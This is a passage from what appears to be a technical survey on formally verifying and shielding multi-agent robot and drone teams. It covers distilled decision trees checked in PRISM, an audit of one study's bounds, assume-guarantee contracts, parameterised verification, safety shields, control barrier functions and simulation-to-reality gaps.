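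The drone study by Farooq and Iqbal takes this approach from trained networks to checked formulas. A team of three, five or seven drones has 200 steps to find three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. Each drone can stay or move in four directions, sees targets up to two cells away, and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells. The researchers proceed in four stages:

1. They record 100,000 decisions by the networks and describe each situation with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target.
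2. They train a tree for each drone. In the five-drone team, a tree has about 1,800 questions and agrees with its network on 97.9% of new decisions.
3. A program translates the trees into PRISM. The model uses only whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12".
4. PRISM checks 18 properties, using pairs of drones for collisions.

How often the trees agree with the networks depends heavily on which features the trees use, and also on the form of the networks' messages. Trees that used only the 14 raw sensor values agreed with the networks on 78.2% of decisions. Networks that exchanged lists of real numbers instead of one of 128 codes performed about as well on the task, but their trees reached only 85% to 86% agreement. A developer who expects to verify a team this way can therefore make the job easier by choosing coded messages before training starts.

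The PRISM model represents the remaining disagreement as noise. At the end of each branch, the drone takes the tree's action with roughly the probability that the network would agree, and otherwise takes a different action at random. Real disagreements are less random, since a network that disagrees with its tree in some situation will tend to do so whenever that situation recurs. Removing the noise made little difference in this study, lowering the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%.

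### Checking the drones two at a time

A collision involves two drones, so the study can check pairs and add up the results. By the union bound,

P(any collision) ≤ Σ_{i<j} P(drones i and j collide).

The bound would not help with a requirement that all the drones stay in radio contact, because that depends on the whole team at once.

The other drones' messages and positions influence what a pair does, so Farooq and Iqbal replaced those neighbours with random movers. They ran 1,000 further episodes and counted how drones moved in different contexts, defined by the region of the grid, the number of neighbours and the distance to them.

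| Drones | Pairs | Total time | Time divided by pairs | Peak memory for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 10 | 52 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 21 | 3 hours 46 minutes | 11 minutes | 12.4 GB |

The number of pairs grows only with the square of the team size, but the memory needed for each pair also rises steeply. The researchers estimate that teams of more than seven or eight drones would need another level of decomposition.

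For five drones, the study reports that 16 of the 18 properties hold, including all five safety properties. The collision probability is 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. In the two reported failures, the team finds all three targets with probability 43.8% instead of 50%, and the drones specialise in different roles less often than required.

### Auditing the drone study

A drone's tree and network disagree on 2.1% of decisions. If the disagreements were independent, at least one would occur in about 99% of 200-step episodes, and after the first one the two runs can diverge completely. The study's worst-case bound therefore adds up the chance of disagreement at every step:

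p_network ≤ p_tree + 200 × 0.021 = 0.003 + 4.2.

The bound is above 1, so it places no limit on the probability, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. It also counts only one drone's decisions. With five drones, any of the five trees can disagree with its network, so the added term would be 21. To keep the bound for five drones under the 1% limit, each tree would have to agree with its network on about 99.9993% of decisions.

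The claim that the results transfer to the networks therefore rests on simulation. The researchers ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with the trees:

| Property | Trees | Networks | Difference, in percentage points | Printed 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Keeping the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
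| Finding at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Finding all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.68 |

According to the study, the safety differences lie within the 95% intervals, but every difference in the table is larger than the margin beside it. Rounding could explain this for collisions, but not for the last four rows. The trees and the networks do behave differently. The trees do worse in all six rows, which is the safer direction for an error, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

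The allowance for errors in the neighbour model is also wrong. The study assumes an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, multiplies it by 21 pairs to get 1.68 points, and concludes that the total stays well below the 1% limit. But the allowance alone exceeds that limit, and adding it to the collision figure for seven drones gives 2.09%. The 0.08 seems to come from a test in which halving the calibration data shifted the figure for the whole team by that amount. If so, multiplying it by 21 was a mistake and the total would be about 0.5%. Even then, such a test measures only how sensitive the result is to the amount of data, so it can't establish how large the error could be.

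Other figures conflict as well:

- One property requires the team to find at least three targets with probability 70%, and another requires it to find all targets within 200 steps with probability 50%. There are only three targets, and the study evaluates every property over 200 steps, so these are the same event. Yet the first property passes and the second fails at 43.8%. If 43.8% is right, both fail and the total is 15 of 18.
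- One of the properties that passed is the faulty formula from the section on specifications, about telling teammates of a target, so that pass means little.
- The study puts the model of one pair at about 160,000 states. Two drones on 400 cells already have 160,000 combinations of starting positions, and the model also contains a step counter, so every later step should add new states.
- The published formula for the running time gives 404 minutes for five drones instead of 52, so it is no guide to larger teams.

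Even with correct arithmetic, the result would not be a sound proof, because the neighbours' behaviour is estimated from data. If a neighbour makes a dangerous move once in 10,000 episodes, the 1,000 calibration episodes will probably not contain it. The best check on the decomposition is the three-drone team, which was small enough to model whole. The sum over pairs gave 0.12% and the joint model gave 0.10%.

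The networks probably meet the collision limit, but the simulation is the better evidence for this. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.12% to 0.31%, without trees or a neighbour model. The trees add a model that an engineer can inspect and reuse, for example by replacing the uniform starting positions with clustered ones and running PRISM again. The engineer would then also need to remeasure the 97.9% agreement, since the trees learned from episodes with uniform starts.

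An operator could also fly the drones with the trees instead of the networks. This would remove the transfer problem, but the drones would find all the targets somewhat less often.

### Repairing the argument

Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing each estimated probability in the neighbour model with a 99% confidence interval. PRISM would then calculate the worst result that any values within the intervals could produce. They expect intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide, a collision bound of about 0.8% and a running time two to three times as long.

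These widths are too optimistic. Half of the contexts have 87 samples or fewer. With 87 samples, the width of a 99% Clopper-Pearson interval ranges from 0.059 for a move that never occurred to about 0.28 for a move that occurred half the time. The bound could end up above 1% unless the researchers collect more data. Wider intervals would also not address the disagreement between trees and networks.

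For larger teams, they suggest checking clusters of nearby drones together and then combining the clusters, which would leave fewer terms to add up. They also recommend monitoring the drones in flight. Finally, they propose replacing the statistics about neighbours with guarantees, such as that a drone within three cells of another sends an "avoid" message with probability at least 90%.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

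A promise of this kind is half of an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may assume about the rest of the system and what it guarantees in return. If every guarantee holds and the contracts are compatible, the engineer does not have to build the joint model.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, extend this reasoning to probabilities. They write ⟨A⟩≥p M ⟨G⟩≥q to mean that whenever component M is part of a system in which A holds with probability at least p, G holds with probability at least q. Their simplest rule has two steps:

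1. Show that M₁ satisfies A with probability at least p, whatever its surroundings do.
2. Show that ⟨A⟩≥p M₂ ⟨G⟩≥q.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least q.

In their example, a controller, M₁, switches off a device, M₂, and sends a warning first with probability 0.8. After a warning the device always powers down correctly, and without one it fails with probability 0.1. Checking the controller alone establishes the assumption that a warning comes first with probability at least 0.8. Checking the device under this assumption gives a failure probability of at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.98.

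The second step covers every controller that warns at least 80% of the time, using linear programming to find the worst case. The engineer can therefore replace the controller with another that meets this threshold without checking the device again. If the engineer had assumed only that warnings come at least half the time, the rule would prove a weaker bound of 0.95.

The method saves work when the assumption is much simpler than the component it describes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues used it to verify several systems that were too large to check as a whole. But their components are written models, so a trained network would first need its own model, such as a distilled tree.

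For learned teams, *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) builds contracts into training. In one task, a rook, a knight and a king move through a maze using their chess moves and press plates that open gates, until the king reaches a throne. An algorithm splits the team's task into subtasks. Each contract specifies a subtask, how to track progress, a time limit and a required probability of success. The agents then train on their subtasks, and the algorithm reassigns any that an agent performs badly.

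When subtasks follow one another, each must succeed with high probability. If ten subtasks each succeed with probability at least 99% from every state in which they can begin, the team succeeds with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A team target of 99% requires about 99.9% per subtask. These probabilities must hold from every starting state, because a subtask's average success rate may be high even if it often fails from the state in which the previous agent usually finishes.

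In three test tasks with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final test episode, and comparable methods needed 7 to 11 times as much training time. The rule for combining contracts is proved, but the evidence that each trained agent meets its contract comes from test episodes, so the team's guarantee is statistical.

The method also assumes that an agent with nothing to do does not interfere with the others. This is true in the maze, where pieces can share a cell, but not at the doorway, where an idle robot can block the way. An engineer could add a rule that idle robots must park away from doors, but would then have to check that the robots obey it.

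### When promises depend on each other

In the controller example, the assumptions run in one direction, from the controller to the device. Agents in a team usually depend on each other, so each one's guarantee relies on the others'. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets every agent assume that all the other agents meet their obligations. Such circular reasoning can be valid, but it can also lead to false conclusions.

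Suppose two robots use a corridor with two lanes, and each starts in its own lane. Each robot guarantees that it stays in its lane as long as the other has done so up to the previous step. Neither can then be the first to leave, so both stay in their lanes forever. This argument is an induction over time. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) notes that researchers have used such induction to justify circular rules since 1981.

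The argument fails if we change the guarantee slightly, so that each robot must stay in its lane only at steps when the other does too. Both robots can then swerve at the same step and collide without violating their guarantees, because each robot's assumption about the other was false.

Promises of progress are riskier to assume. Suppose each robot at the doorway promises to go through eventually if the other does. Both robots can keep these promises by waiting forever, so an engineer who assumes each promise to prove the other would be wrong to conclude that both get through. Induction over time cannot fix this, because there is no first step at which "eventually" fails.

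The usual remedy is to put the promises in order. *TaDA Live* (2019), a method for proving that concurrent programs finish, assigns each obligation to a layer. A component that still has an obligation to fulfil may rely only on obligations in lower layers, so the dependencies cannot form a cycle. At the doorway, A could guarantee to go without assuming anything about B, and B could guarantee to go once A is through. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), a proof rule also allows some circular reasoning about progress, but it needs more care than the rules for safety.

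Contracts give a more general answer to the open question from Marzari and colleagues. Checking the agents separately is enough if each agent meets its guarantee under its stated assumptions, the guarantees together imply the team's requirement, and the assumptions do not depend on each other through invalid circular reasoning. The engineer still has to find suitable contracts, which is hard for a trained team because its agents may rely on behavior that nobody has written down.

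### Proving a result for any number of agents

A contract-based proof usually covers one particular team. Parameterised verification tries to determine whether a property holds for every team size. If a cutoff exists, it is enough to check the small teams up to that size.

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives an example in which robots each move forward along their own track. A robot's sensor can be wrong by one position in either direction. The robot must stop in the goal region, positions 2 to 4, and it halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. A reading of 3 means the true position is between 2 and 4, and at position 4 every possible reading is at least 3, so the robot always stops in time.

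The property they timed is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. "Knows" means that the statement is true in every situation that looks the same to the robot. The formula mentions two robots, and for this class of systems the cutoff equals the number of robots mentioned, so two robots are enough.

| Robots | States | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | Under 0.1 seconds |
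| 30 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 18 seconds |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 14 minutes |
| 90 | Unknown | No result after an hour |

The model checker could handle 10⁵⁷ states because it stores sets of states as compressed diagrams instead of lists. Direct checking still failed at 90 robots, but the check with two robots covers every team size.

The proof shows that extra robots make no difference to the two in the formula. Removing the extra robots from any run of a large team leaves a valid run of the small team. Conversely, any run of the small team can be extended to a large team by having the extra robots copy one of the two, so that they never interfere.

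This requires strong assumptions. All the robots must be copies of one template. At each step, either one robot acts alone or all of them take the same action together, so no robot can block another or send it a private message. The formulas cannot use the "next step" operator, because it would let them count the robots, which would make the problem undecidable. The method also doesn't calculate probabilities, so it cannot show that a collision happens in fewer than 1% of episodes.

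Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Kouvaros describes extensions to teams with several roles and to agents that interact one at a time with their environment. For one such class of systems, an efficient algorithm finds the cutoff if the environment can never block a lone agent and allows each interaction in only one state. Some systems have no cutoff, often because they contain a cycle that can repeat only as many times as there are agents.

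*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) represents teams of every size with logical formulas, without using a cutoff, and searches backwards from the unsafe states to see whether any team can reach them. In its example, robots attack a position defended by a cannon whose shots always hit at least one robot at the targeted waypoint but may miss others. A single attacker cannot get past a well-run defence, but two that arrive together may, so an engineer who tested only against single attackers would wrongly call the defence safe. The search always finishes if the system's rules and the property being checked meet a condition on how they are written. Otherwise, it may run forever.

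### Teams of neural agents of any size

These methods assume that the agents follow written rules. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends parameterised verification to agents that contain neural networks. The network interprets what an agent perceives, and a hand-written rule turns the result into a set of permitted actions. The rule could copy the network's preferred action, which would cover some fully learned policies, but the published experiments did not test this.

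The method replaces all the agents that the formula does not mention with a single "zero-one" agent, which records which states at least one of them occupies, but not how many occupy each state. For a property that must hold in every run, it is enough to check two systems, one with only the agents in the formula and one that adds the zero-one agent.

The test case is a colony that needs guarding. Each agent starts with 3 health points. Guarding costs 2 points, and resting restores 1 if another agent is on guard. If nobody guards, everyone loses 3 points. A small neural network determines whether an agent volunteers. Its one input is the agent's health, and it has two hidden layers of four units. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

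No team size guarantees that two given agents survive even one step, because all the volunteers may choose to rest. A weaker property requires only that two agents are still alive after a given time in some run. A colony of two can achieve this for two steps, but three to five steps require at least three agents. The method can therefore also find the smallest team able to do a job.

The checks can still cover only a few steps. With the zero-one agent and three others, a five-step check took 37 minutes, and the three-step and six-step checks did not finish within an hour.

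The model also restricts how agents can affect each other. An agent's next state can depend on which actions the team took, but not on who took them or how many did. Suppose three robots are at a doorway that jams if two enter at once. The set of actions is "go" and "wait" whether one robot goes and two wait or two go and one waits, so the model cannot represent the difference between a safe passage and a jam.

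## Blocking unsafe actions while the agents run

A shield allows a joint action only if the team can still stay safe afterwards, whatever actions the networks output next. Because this guarantee does not depend on the trained policies, a shield can protect a team whose networks are too complex to verify.

### Computing the safe states

For a finite model, a program finds the safe states by working backwards from the collisions:

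1. It starts with every joint state that is not a collision.
2. It removes each state in which every joint action has at least one possible outcome outside the set.
3. It repeats step 2 until no more states drop out.

Every remaining state has at least one joint action whose possible outcomes are all in the set. The shield allows only such actions, so a team that starts in the set never leaves it.

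Suppose a robot at full speed needs two cells to stop, and a stalled robot blocks the doorway one cell ahead. The robots have not collided yet, but every action the moving robot can take leads to a collision, so the first pass removes this state. The next pass removes the states from which the robot cannot avoid reaching the one just removed.

The shield would also prevent the collisions in the model-checking example, which happened in 10% of episodes because B followed too closely when A's wheels slipped. When A is in the doorway and B is outside, (go, go) can cause a collision, so the shield makes B wait until A is through. This delays B by about one step.

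A shield can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, or give the agent a list of allowed actions beforehand. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that neither kind of shield interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule.

This works for "never collide", but the doorway requirement allows collisions in 1% of episodes. Blocking only the actions that look too risky at each step does not enforce that limit. If a shield allows a 0.1% collision risk per step, the total risk can reach 18% over 200 steps.

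Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit of this kind and leave every safe policy unrestricted. Suppose a robot's job takes it to one of two doors with equal probability, each door has a reckless action that always causes a collision, and the limit on the chance of a collision is 50%. A policy that is reckless at only one door meets the limit. But a shield that allows all such policies has to permit the reckless action at both doors, so it also allows a policy that always collides. As a compromise, the researchers propose a shield that starts strict and permits more behaviour only while the total risk stays within the limit.

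### What separate shields give up

A central shield needs every robot's choice in advance, and it must be computed over the whole joint state space, which is far too large for the ten warehouse robots. These are two reasons to give each robot its own shield, with a list of allowed actions that depends only on what that robot can observe.

Without communication, separate lists keep the doorway safe only if at most one robot may go, as with the local rules discussed earlier. At each step, they therefore allow at most two of the three safe pairs: (go, wait), (wait, go) and (wait, wait). *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses an equivalent example to show that a more cautious design allows even fewer. If each robot may go only when going is safe whatever the other does, neither may go, and only (wait, wait) is allowed.

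The loss grows with the number of robots. If n robots stand around a doorway that fits one, a central shield allows n + 1 joint actions, because any one robot can go or all can wait. Separate lists allow only two, because only one chosen robot has permission to go. That permission can pass from robot to robot if they can all observe what decides whose turn it is. For example, A could go on odd time steps and B on even ones, but this is safe only while their clocks agree.

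| Shield | How it works | Safe pairs allowed at the doorway | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Checks the whole joint action | 3 | Communication at every step and a model of the whole team |
| Factored | Divides the environment among several shields, each checking the robots in its part together | 3, if one shield covers both robots | Communication within each part and safe handovers |
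| Decentralised | Starts from one safe joint action and lengthens each robot's list while every combination stays safe | 2 | A central shield to start from |
| Compositional | Lets each robot rely on guarantees from robots earlier in a fixed order | 2 | An order without cycles |
| Contract-based | Certifies the promises of all robots together | 2 | A search for suitable promises |

Some papers also use "factored" for separate lists that must be safe whatever a teammate does, the design that allows only (wait, wait).

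### Local shields with memory

A robot that sees the same thing at every step needs more than its current observation to know when to move. Yang and Yoshida therefore add memory to the shields in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (April 2026). The designer writes a short program that specifies which joint states may come next, and a compiler turns it into one shield for each robot. Each shield tracks all the situations that fit the robot's observations so far and allows only actions that are permitted in all of them. In one example, two blind robots reach their targets safely because the program fixes the order of their moves.

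When the safe joint actions do not split neatly into separate lists, the compiler picks the lists that allow the most safe combinations. At the doorway, it would have to choose one robot to receive "go".

The main tests used two or three robots on small grids. The table shows results for a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, where each robot picked at random from its allowed actions. The strict shield mostly keeps the robots where they are, and the permissive shield allows as much movement as the method can allow.

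| Robots | View | Shield | Collision | No action the shield can guarantee | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not applicable | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Strict | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | Blind | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | Not applicable | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
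| 3 | 2 cells | Strict | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields prevented every collision, but the strict one also prevented most successes. The permissive shield more than tripled the success rate of two robots that could see two cells, because most of their unshielded runs had ended in a collision. With learned policies on a 3 by 3 grid, using the permissive shield from the start and adding it after training were among the best options.

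In 41.4% of runs, three robots with a one-cell view reached a point where the shield allowed no action. A real robot would still have to do something, and standing still is safe only if the other robots' shields account for it. The study counts a collision only when two robots end a step in the same cell, so the table leaves out cases where two robots swap cells.

### Shields based on promises

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, lets each agent's shield permit more actions by relying on other agents' promises. In its Pressure Plate task, two holders open doors by standing on plates while a runner crosses to a goal. For safety, the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Its shield can never let it through a door if the holders might walk away. The runner can cross once the holders promise to stay and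 their own shields enforce that promise.

To certify a set of promises, the method adds a monitor for each one to the model and repeats the backward calculation. A state survives only if each agent can be given a list of actions such that every combination of actions from those lists is safe and keeps all the promises. The set is certified if the promises together imply the team's rule and the starting state survives. Because the calculation checks all the promises at once, they can depend on each other without invalid circular reasoning.

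Before training, the program certifies as many sets as it can find. During training, it tries them and favours those with the highest team reward, switching only between episodes.

| Task | Agents | Safety rule | Sets of promises tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 cars behind an uncontrolled leader | Keep every gap within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | 2 | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
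| Flatland | 2 trains | Never deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | Never try to load food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | Keep a way back for the runner | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | Give way to a robot carrying a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |

In Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE, no set of separate shields could enforce the rule without promises. In the other three tasks, promises raised the reward closer to that of a team with a central shield and a central controller. The study presents the rewards as learning curves from three training runs per setting, so it gives no single figure for the remaining gap in reward. Its claim of zero violations rests on the proof, which holds if the model includes every outcome that can happen.

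The tests do not show that the search works for large teams. With 64 possible promises per agent, two agents have 4,096 combinations, three have 262,144 and ten have about 10^18.

### Control barrier functions

Drones and vehicles have continuous speeds and steering angles, so a shield cannot list every action. The usual guard for them is a control barrier function, which gives each state x a number h(x). The system should stay in the region where h is at least zero. In every state of that region, some available action must satisfy

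dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive constant. The function may fall quickly when h is large, but not at all when h is zero. If the system always obeys the condition, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

Suppose two robots drive towards each other and must stay at least 1 metre apart. The designer can use h = d − 1, where d is the distance between them in metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the robots may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second when they are 5 metres apart, at 0.5 metres per second when they are 2 metres apart, and not at all at 1 metre.

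A safety filter takes the policy's preferred action and finds the closest one that satisfies the condition. For many robots, the condition is linear in the action, so a solver can do this many times a second. If each robot has its own filter, the robots can share the limit equally, so at 5 metres each may approach at 1 metre per second.

This example assumes that the robots can change speed instantly. If each can brake at no more than 0.1 metres per second squared, two robots 5 metres apart can stop in time only if they are closing at less than about 1.26 metres per second. The function d − 1 would allow 2 metres per second, so a valid function has to account for speed and braking. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as finding a function that stays valid when actions are limited, since using one afterwards is straightforward.

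### One function for every neighbourhood

A barrier function of the joint state would have too many inputs for a large team and would work for only one team size. A graph control barrier function takes as input only one agent and the agents and obstacles near it, and every agent applies the same function to its own neighbourhood. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, trained one with 16 agents and tested it with more than 1,000.

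Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, added a theorem that covers teams of any size. For each agent i, the condition is

Σⱼ (∂h/∂xⱼ) ẋⱼ ≥ −α h,

where the sum covers agent i and its neighbours, and ẋⱼ is the rate at which the state of j changes. Neighbours at the edge of the sensing range must have no effect on h or its slope, so that h does not jump when an agent comes into view. If the condition holds for every agent in every state, and h is negative whenever there is a collision, then a team that starts with h at least zero for every agent never collides. The number of agents does not matter because each condition involves only one neighbourhood.

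GCBF+ represents both h and the policy as neural networks. Training cannot check the condition everywhere, so it penalises violations at sampled states:

- h should be positive in states labelled safe.
- h should be negative in states labelled unsafe.
- h should never fall faster than the condition allows.

A state counts as unsafe if there is already a collision. It counts as safe if a simulation of the current policy stays free of collisions for a fixed number of steps, 32 in most tests. Other states, such as one where an agent has not collided yet but is moving too fast to brake, get no label.

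Zhang, So and colleagues trained GCBF+ with 8 agents and tested it with up to 1,024 in simulation. With more than 1,000 agents, over 80% avoided all collisions, well short of the theorem's guarantee that none would collide. Some agents may have started outside the safe region, the condition may have failed in states that training never sampled, or the simulator's time steps may have been too coarse for a proof that assumes continuous time.

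The percentages also count individual agents. If 80% of 1,024 agents stay safe, about 200 collide, and the episode fails any rule that forbids all collisions. In two other environments with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents reached their goals safely, so up to 20 did not.

Researchers still build on GCBF+, though it is no longer the newest method. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) builds symmetries into the networks. For example, if the whole scene rotates, the correct action rotates with it, so the network does not have to learn each orientation separately. The paper reports better safety and success rates than earlier methods, but it still trains the networks on samples. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) cites other methods that build on GCBF+, including hGCBF,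 for teams of different kinds of robots, and a version that combines graph barrier functions with the learning algorithm PPO.

### Verifying a learned barrier function

To close the gap between the theorem and the samples, a verifier has to prove two statements about the trained function:

- In every state where h is at least zero, some action within the robot's limits satisfies the barrier condition.
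- In every unsafe state, h is negative.

The barrier condition is harder to prove because it depends on the network's slope as well as its output. By the chain rule, the slope is a product of terms from every layer, and each term changes with the input. The verifier also has to bound the robot's dynamics.

Exact solvers can handle this only for small networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends bound propagation to the barrier function's slope. The method bounds each product of two terms with planes, as verifiers do for attention layers, and approximates the dynamics linearly, with an error margin. As in branch-and-bound, it splits any region where the bounds are too loose. It can verify larger networks than earlier solvers could, and it isn't limited to ReLU networks.

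The number of state variables still limits verification, especially for teams. If an agent on a flat floor has five neighbours, their relative positions and velocities alone give the barrier function 20 inputs. Splitting each input's range in two produces about a million regions. The barrier-function benchmark in the 2026 verification competition had only two to six inputs. GCBF+ also uses attention to combine information about an agent's neighbours, and describes formal verification of its networks as difficult, if not impossible.

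Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, include a verifier in the training loop. Each state it finds that violates the certificate's conditions becomes a new training example. The conditions include a margin for errors in the dynamics model. In addition to covering safety, the method trains a companion function to show that the agents reach their goals.

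Zhou and colleagues handle larger teams by verifying a small system, then reusing its controllers and functions in a larger one whose parts have the same structure. They tested this in simulations of robot teams and vehicle platoons. The reuse saves a great deal of work, but it applies only if the larger team has no new kind of neighbourhood, such as a junction where more robots meet than in the small system.

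A statistical guarantee requires less computation. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) cites work that uses conformal prediction, a method for deriving error bounds from a set of test samples. These bounds hold with a stated confidence for states drawn in the same way as the samples, so the function could still fail in a rare state.

### How guards fail

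A filter that only blocks unsafe actions can't make agents finish their task, and it can leave them deadlocked. If two robots meet head-on in a corridor and both obey the filter described above, they keep slowing down as the distance between them approaches 1 metre, and neither gets past. In the GCBF+ tests, fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded. A reinforcement learning method tested for comparison kept nearly all its agents moving to their goals, but far more of them collided than with GCBF+. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as a controller and leaves obstacles out of its scaling tests because of the controller's known deadlocks.

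Some deadlocks are easier to prevent than others. In Flatland, two trains facing each other on a single track cannot reverse, so the designer can label that state unsafe and let the shield keep the trains out of it. Forbidding the state would be too strict for two robots waiting at a doorway, because they can still get through if they have a rule about who goes first.

A shield that enforces "never collide" uses the model's list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so it still works if A's wheels slip in 20% of steps instead of the modeled 10%. But if the model leaves out slipping altogether, the shield lets B follow A straight into the doorway, and they can collide again.

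Shields that enforce a probability limit also need accurate probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield for the worst case within a range of probabilities, and the engineer can estimate this range from samples. More samples narrow the range, so the shield can allow more actions. The guarantee then holds with the same confidence as the estimated range and still depends on the model having the right states and outcomes.

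**Delayed messages.** Suppose the two robots in the barrier example start from rest 5 metres apart and always approach at the highest speed that the filter allows. If their distance readings are half a second old, they stay more than 1 metre apart. If the readings are one second old, the robots break the 1-metre limit after about 2.7 seconds, because each reading shows more space than is left. The designer can correct for this by subtracting from each reading the furthest the robots could have travelled during the longest possible delay. If the delay has no upper limit, the robots need a rule for what to do when messages stop, and braking is safe only if they can still stop in time.

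Each neighbour adds a condition that a robot's action must satisfy, and a robot with weak motors may have no action that satisfies them all. For example, a robot between two others that are closing in may have to move away from both. Zhang, So and colleagues tested a hand-written filter that brakes as hard as possible when no action meets every condition. Nearly all agents stayed safe, but few reached their goals. The researchers suspect that the remaining collisions came from using a continuous-time rule in a simulator that moves in steps.

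Sharing the limit equally works only if both robots obey it. If B is a forklift without a filter and keeps driving, A will slow down and stop, and B will hit it. GCBF+ has the same weakness because its condition for one agent depends on its neighbours following the same trained policy.

The designer can instead have the guard assume that outsiders will make the worst possible moves. In a grid game in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield rates each action by the risk that an opponent moving this way would capture the agent. The agent quickly learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided the opponent. At the doorway, such a shield would let A enter only if B were too far away to get there before A was through. B might rarely be that far away in a busy warehouse. The guard therefore has to distinguish teammates from outsiders, because treating everyone as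 an outsider can bring the team to a standstill, and treating a forklift as a teammate can cause a collision.

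## Moving from simulation to the real system in stages

A guard that works in a simulator without forklifts can fail in a warehouse that has them. Developers therefore give a trained team control of the real system in stages. Each stage adds something the previous one left out and limits the harm a failure can do.

### How simulation and reality differ

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is any difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the effect of those differences on one policy:

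G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected return of policy π. No simulator matches reality exactly, but a policy can still transfer well if the mismatches do not affect it. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), a robot arm followed movements that reached it 90 to 290 milliseconds late. Its average error was 3.7 cm in simulation and 4.5 cm on the real arm.

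Teams of robots face additional gaps between simulation and reality, including differences in timing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained robot cars to build structures from blocks in a simulator where all the cars finish each action together. A real car takes longer to move one block from a standstill than when it is already rolling, so some cars are still busy when others need a new action. As a result, the same joint action can lead to a different next state. The trained team succeeded in 96.9% of episodes in the training simulator, but in only 14 of 30 in a more realistic simulator that reproduces the uneven timing.

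**Late and lost messages.** *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) notes that training usually assumes synchronised observations, instant actions and no lost messages. Suppose ten robots each send their position to the nine others at every time step, and the network drops 5% of messages at random. All 90 messages arrive in only about 1% of steps, so the robots almost never meet the conditions they trained in. The paper adds a component that estimates the current state from old messages and leaves the trained policies unchanged. That component must also be verified. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) measures how well a trained policy tolerates delays.

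According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people usually follow set paths and react in simple ways, and a policy may learn to exploit this. Real people also learn how the robots behave. Warehouse workers who notice that the robots always stop for them may start stepping in front of the robots. Recordings made before the robots arrived would not show this.

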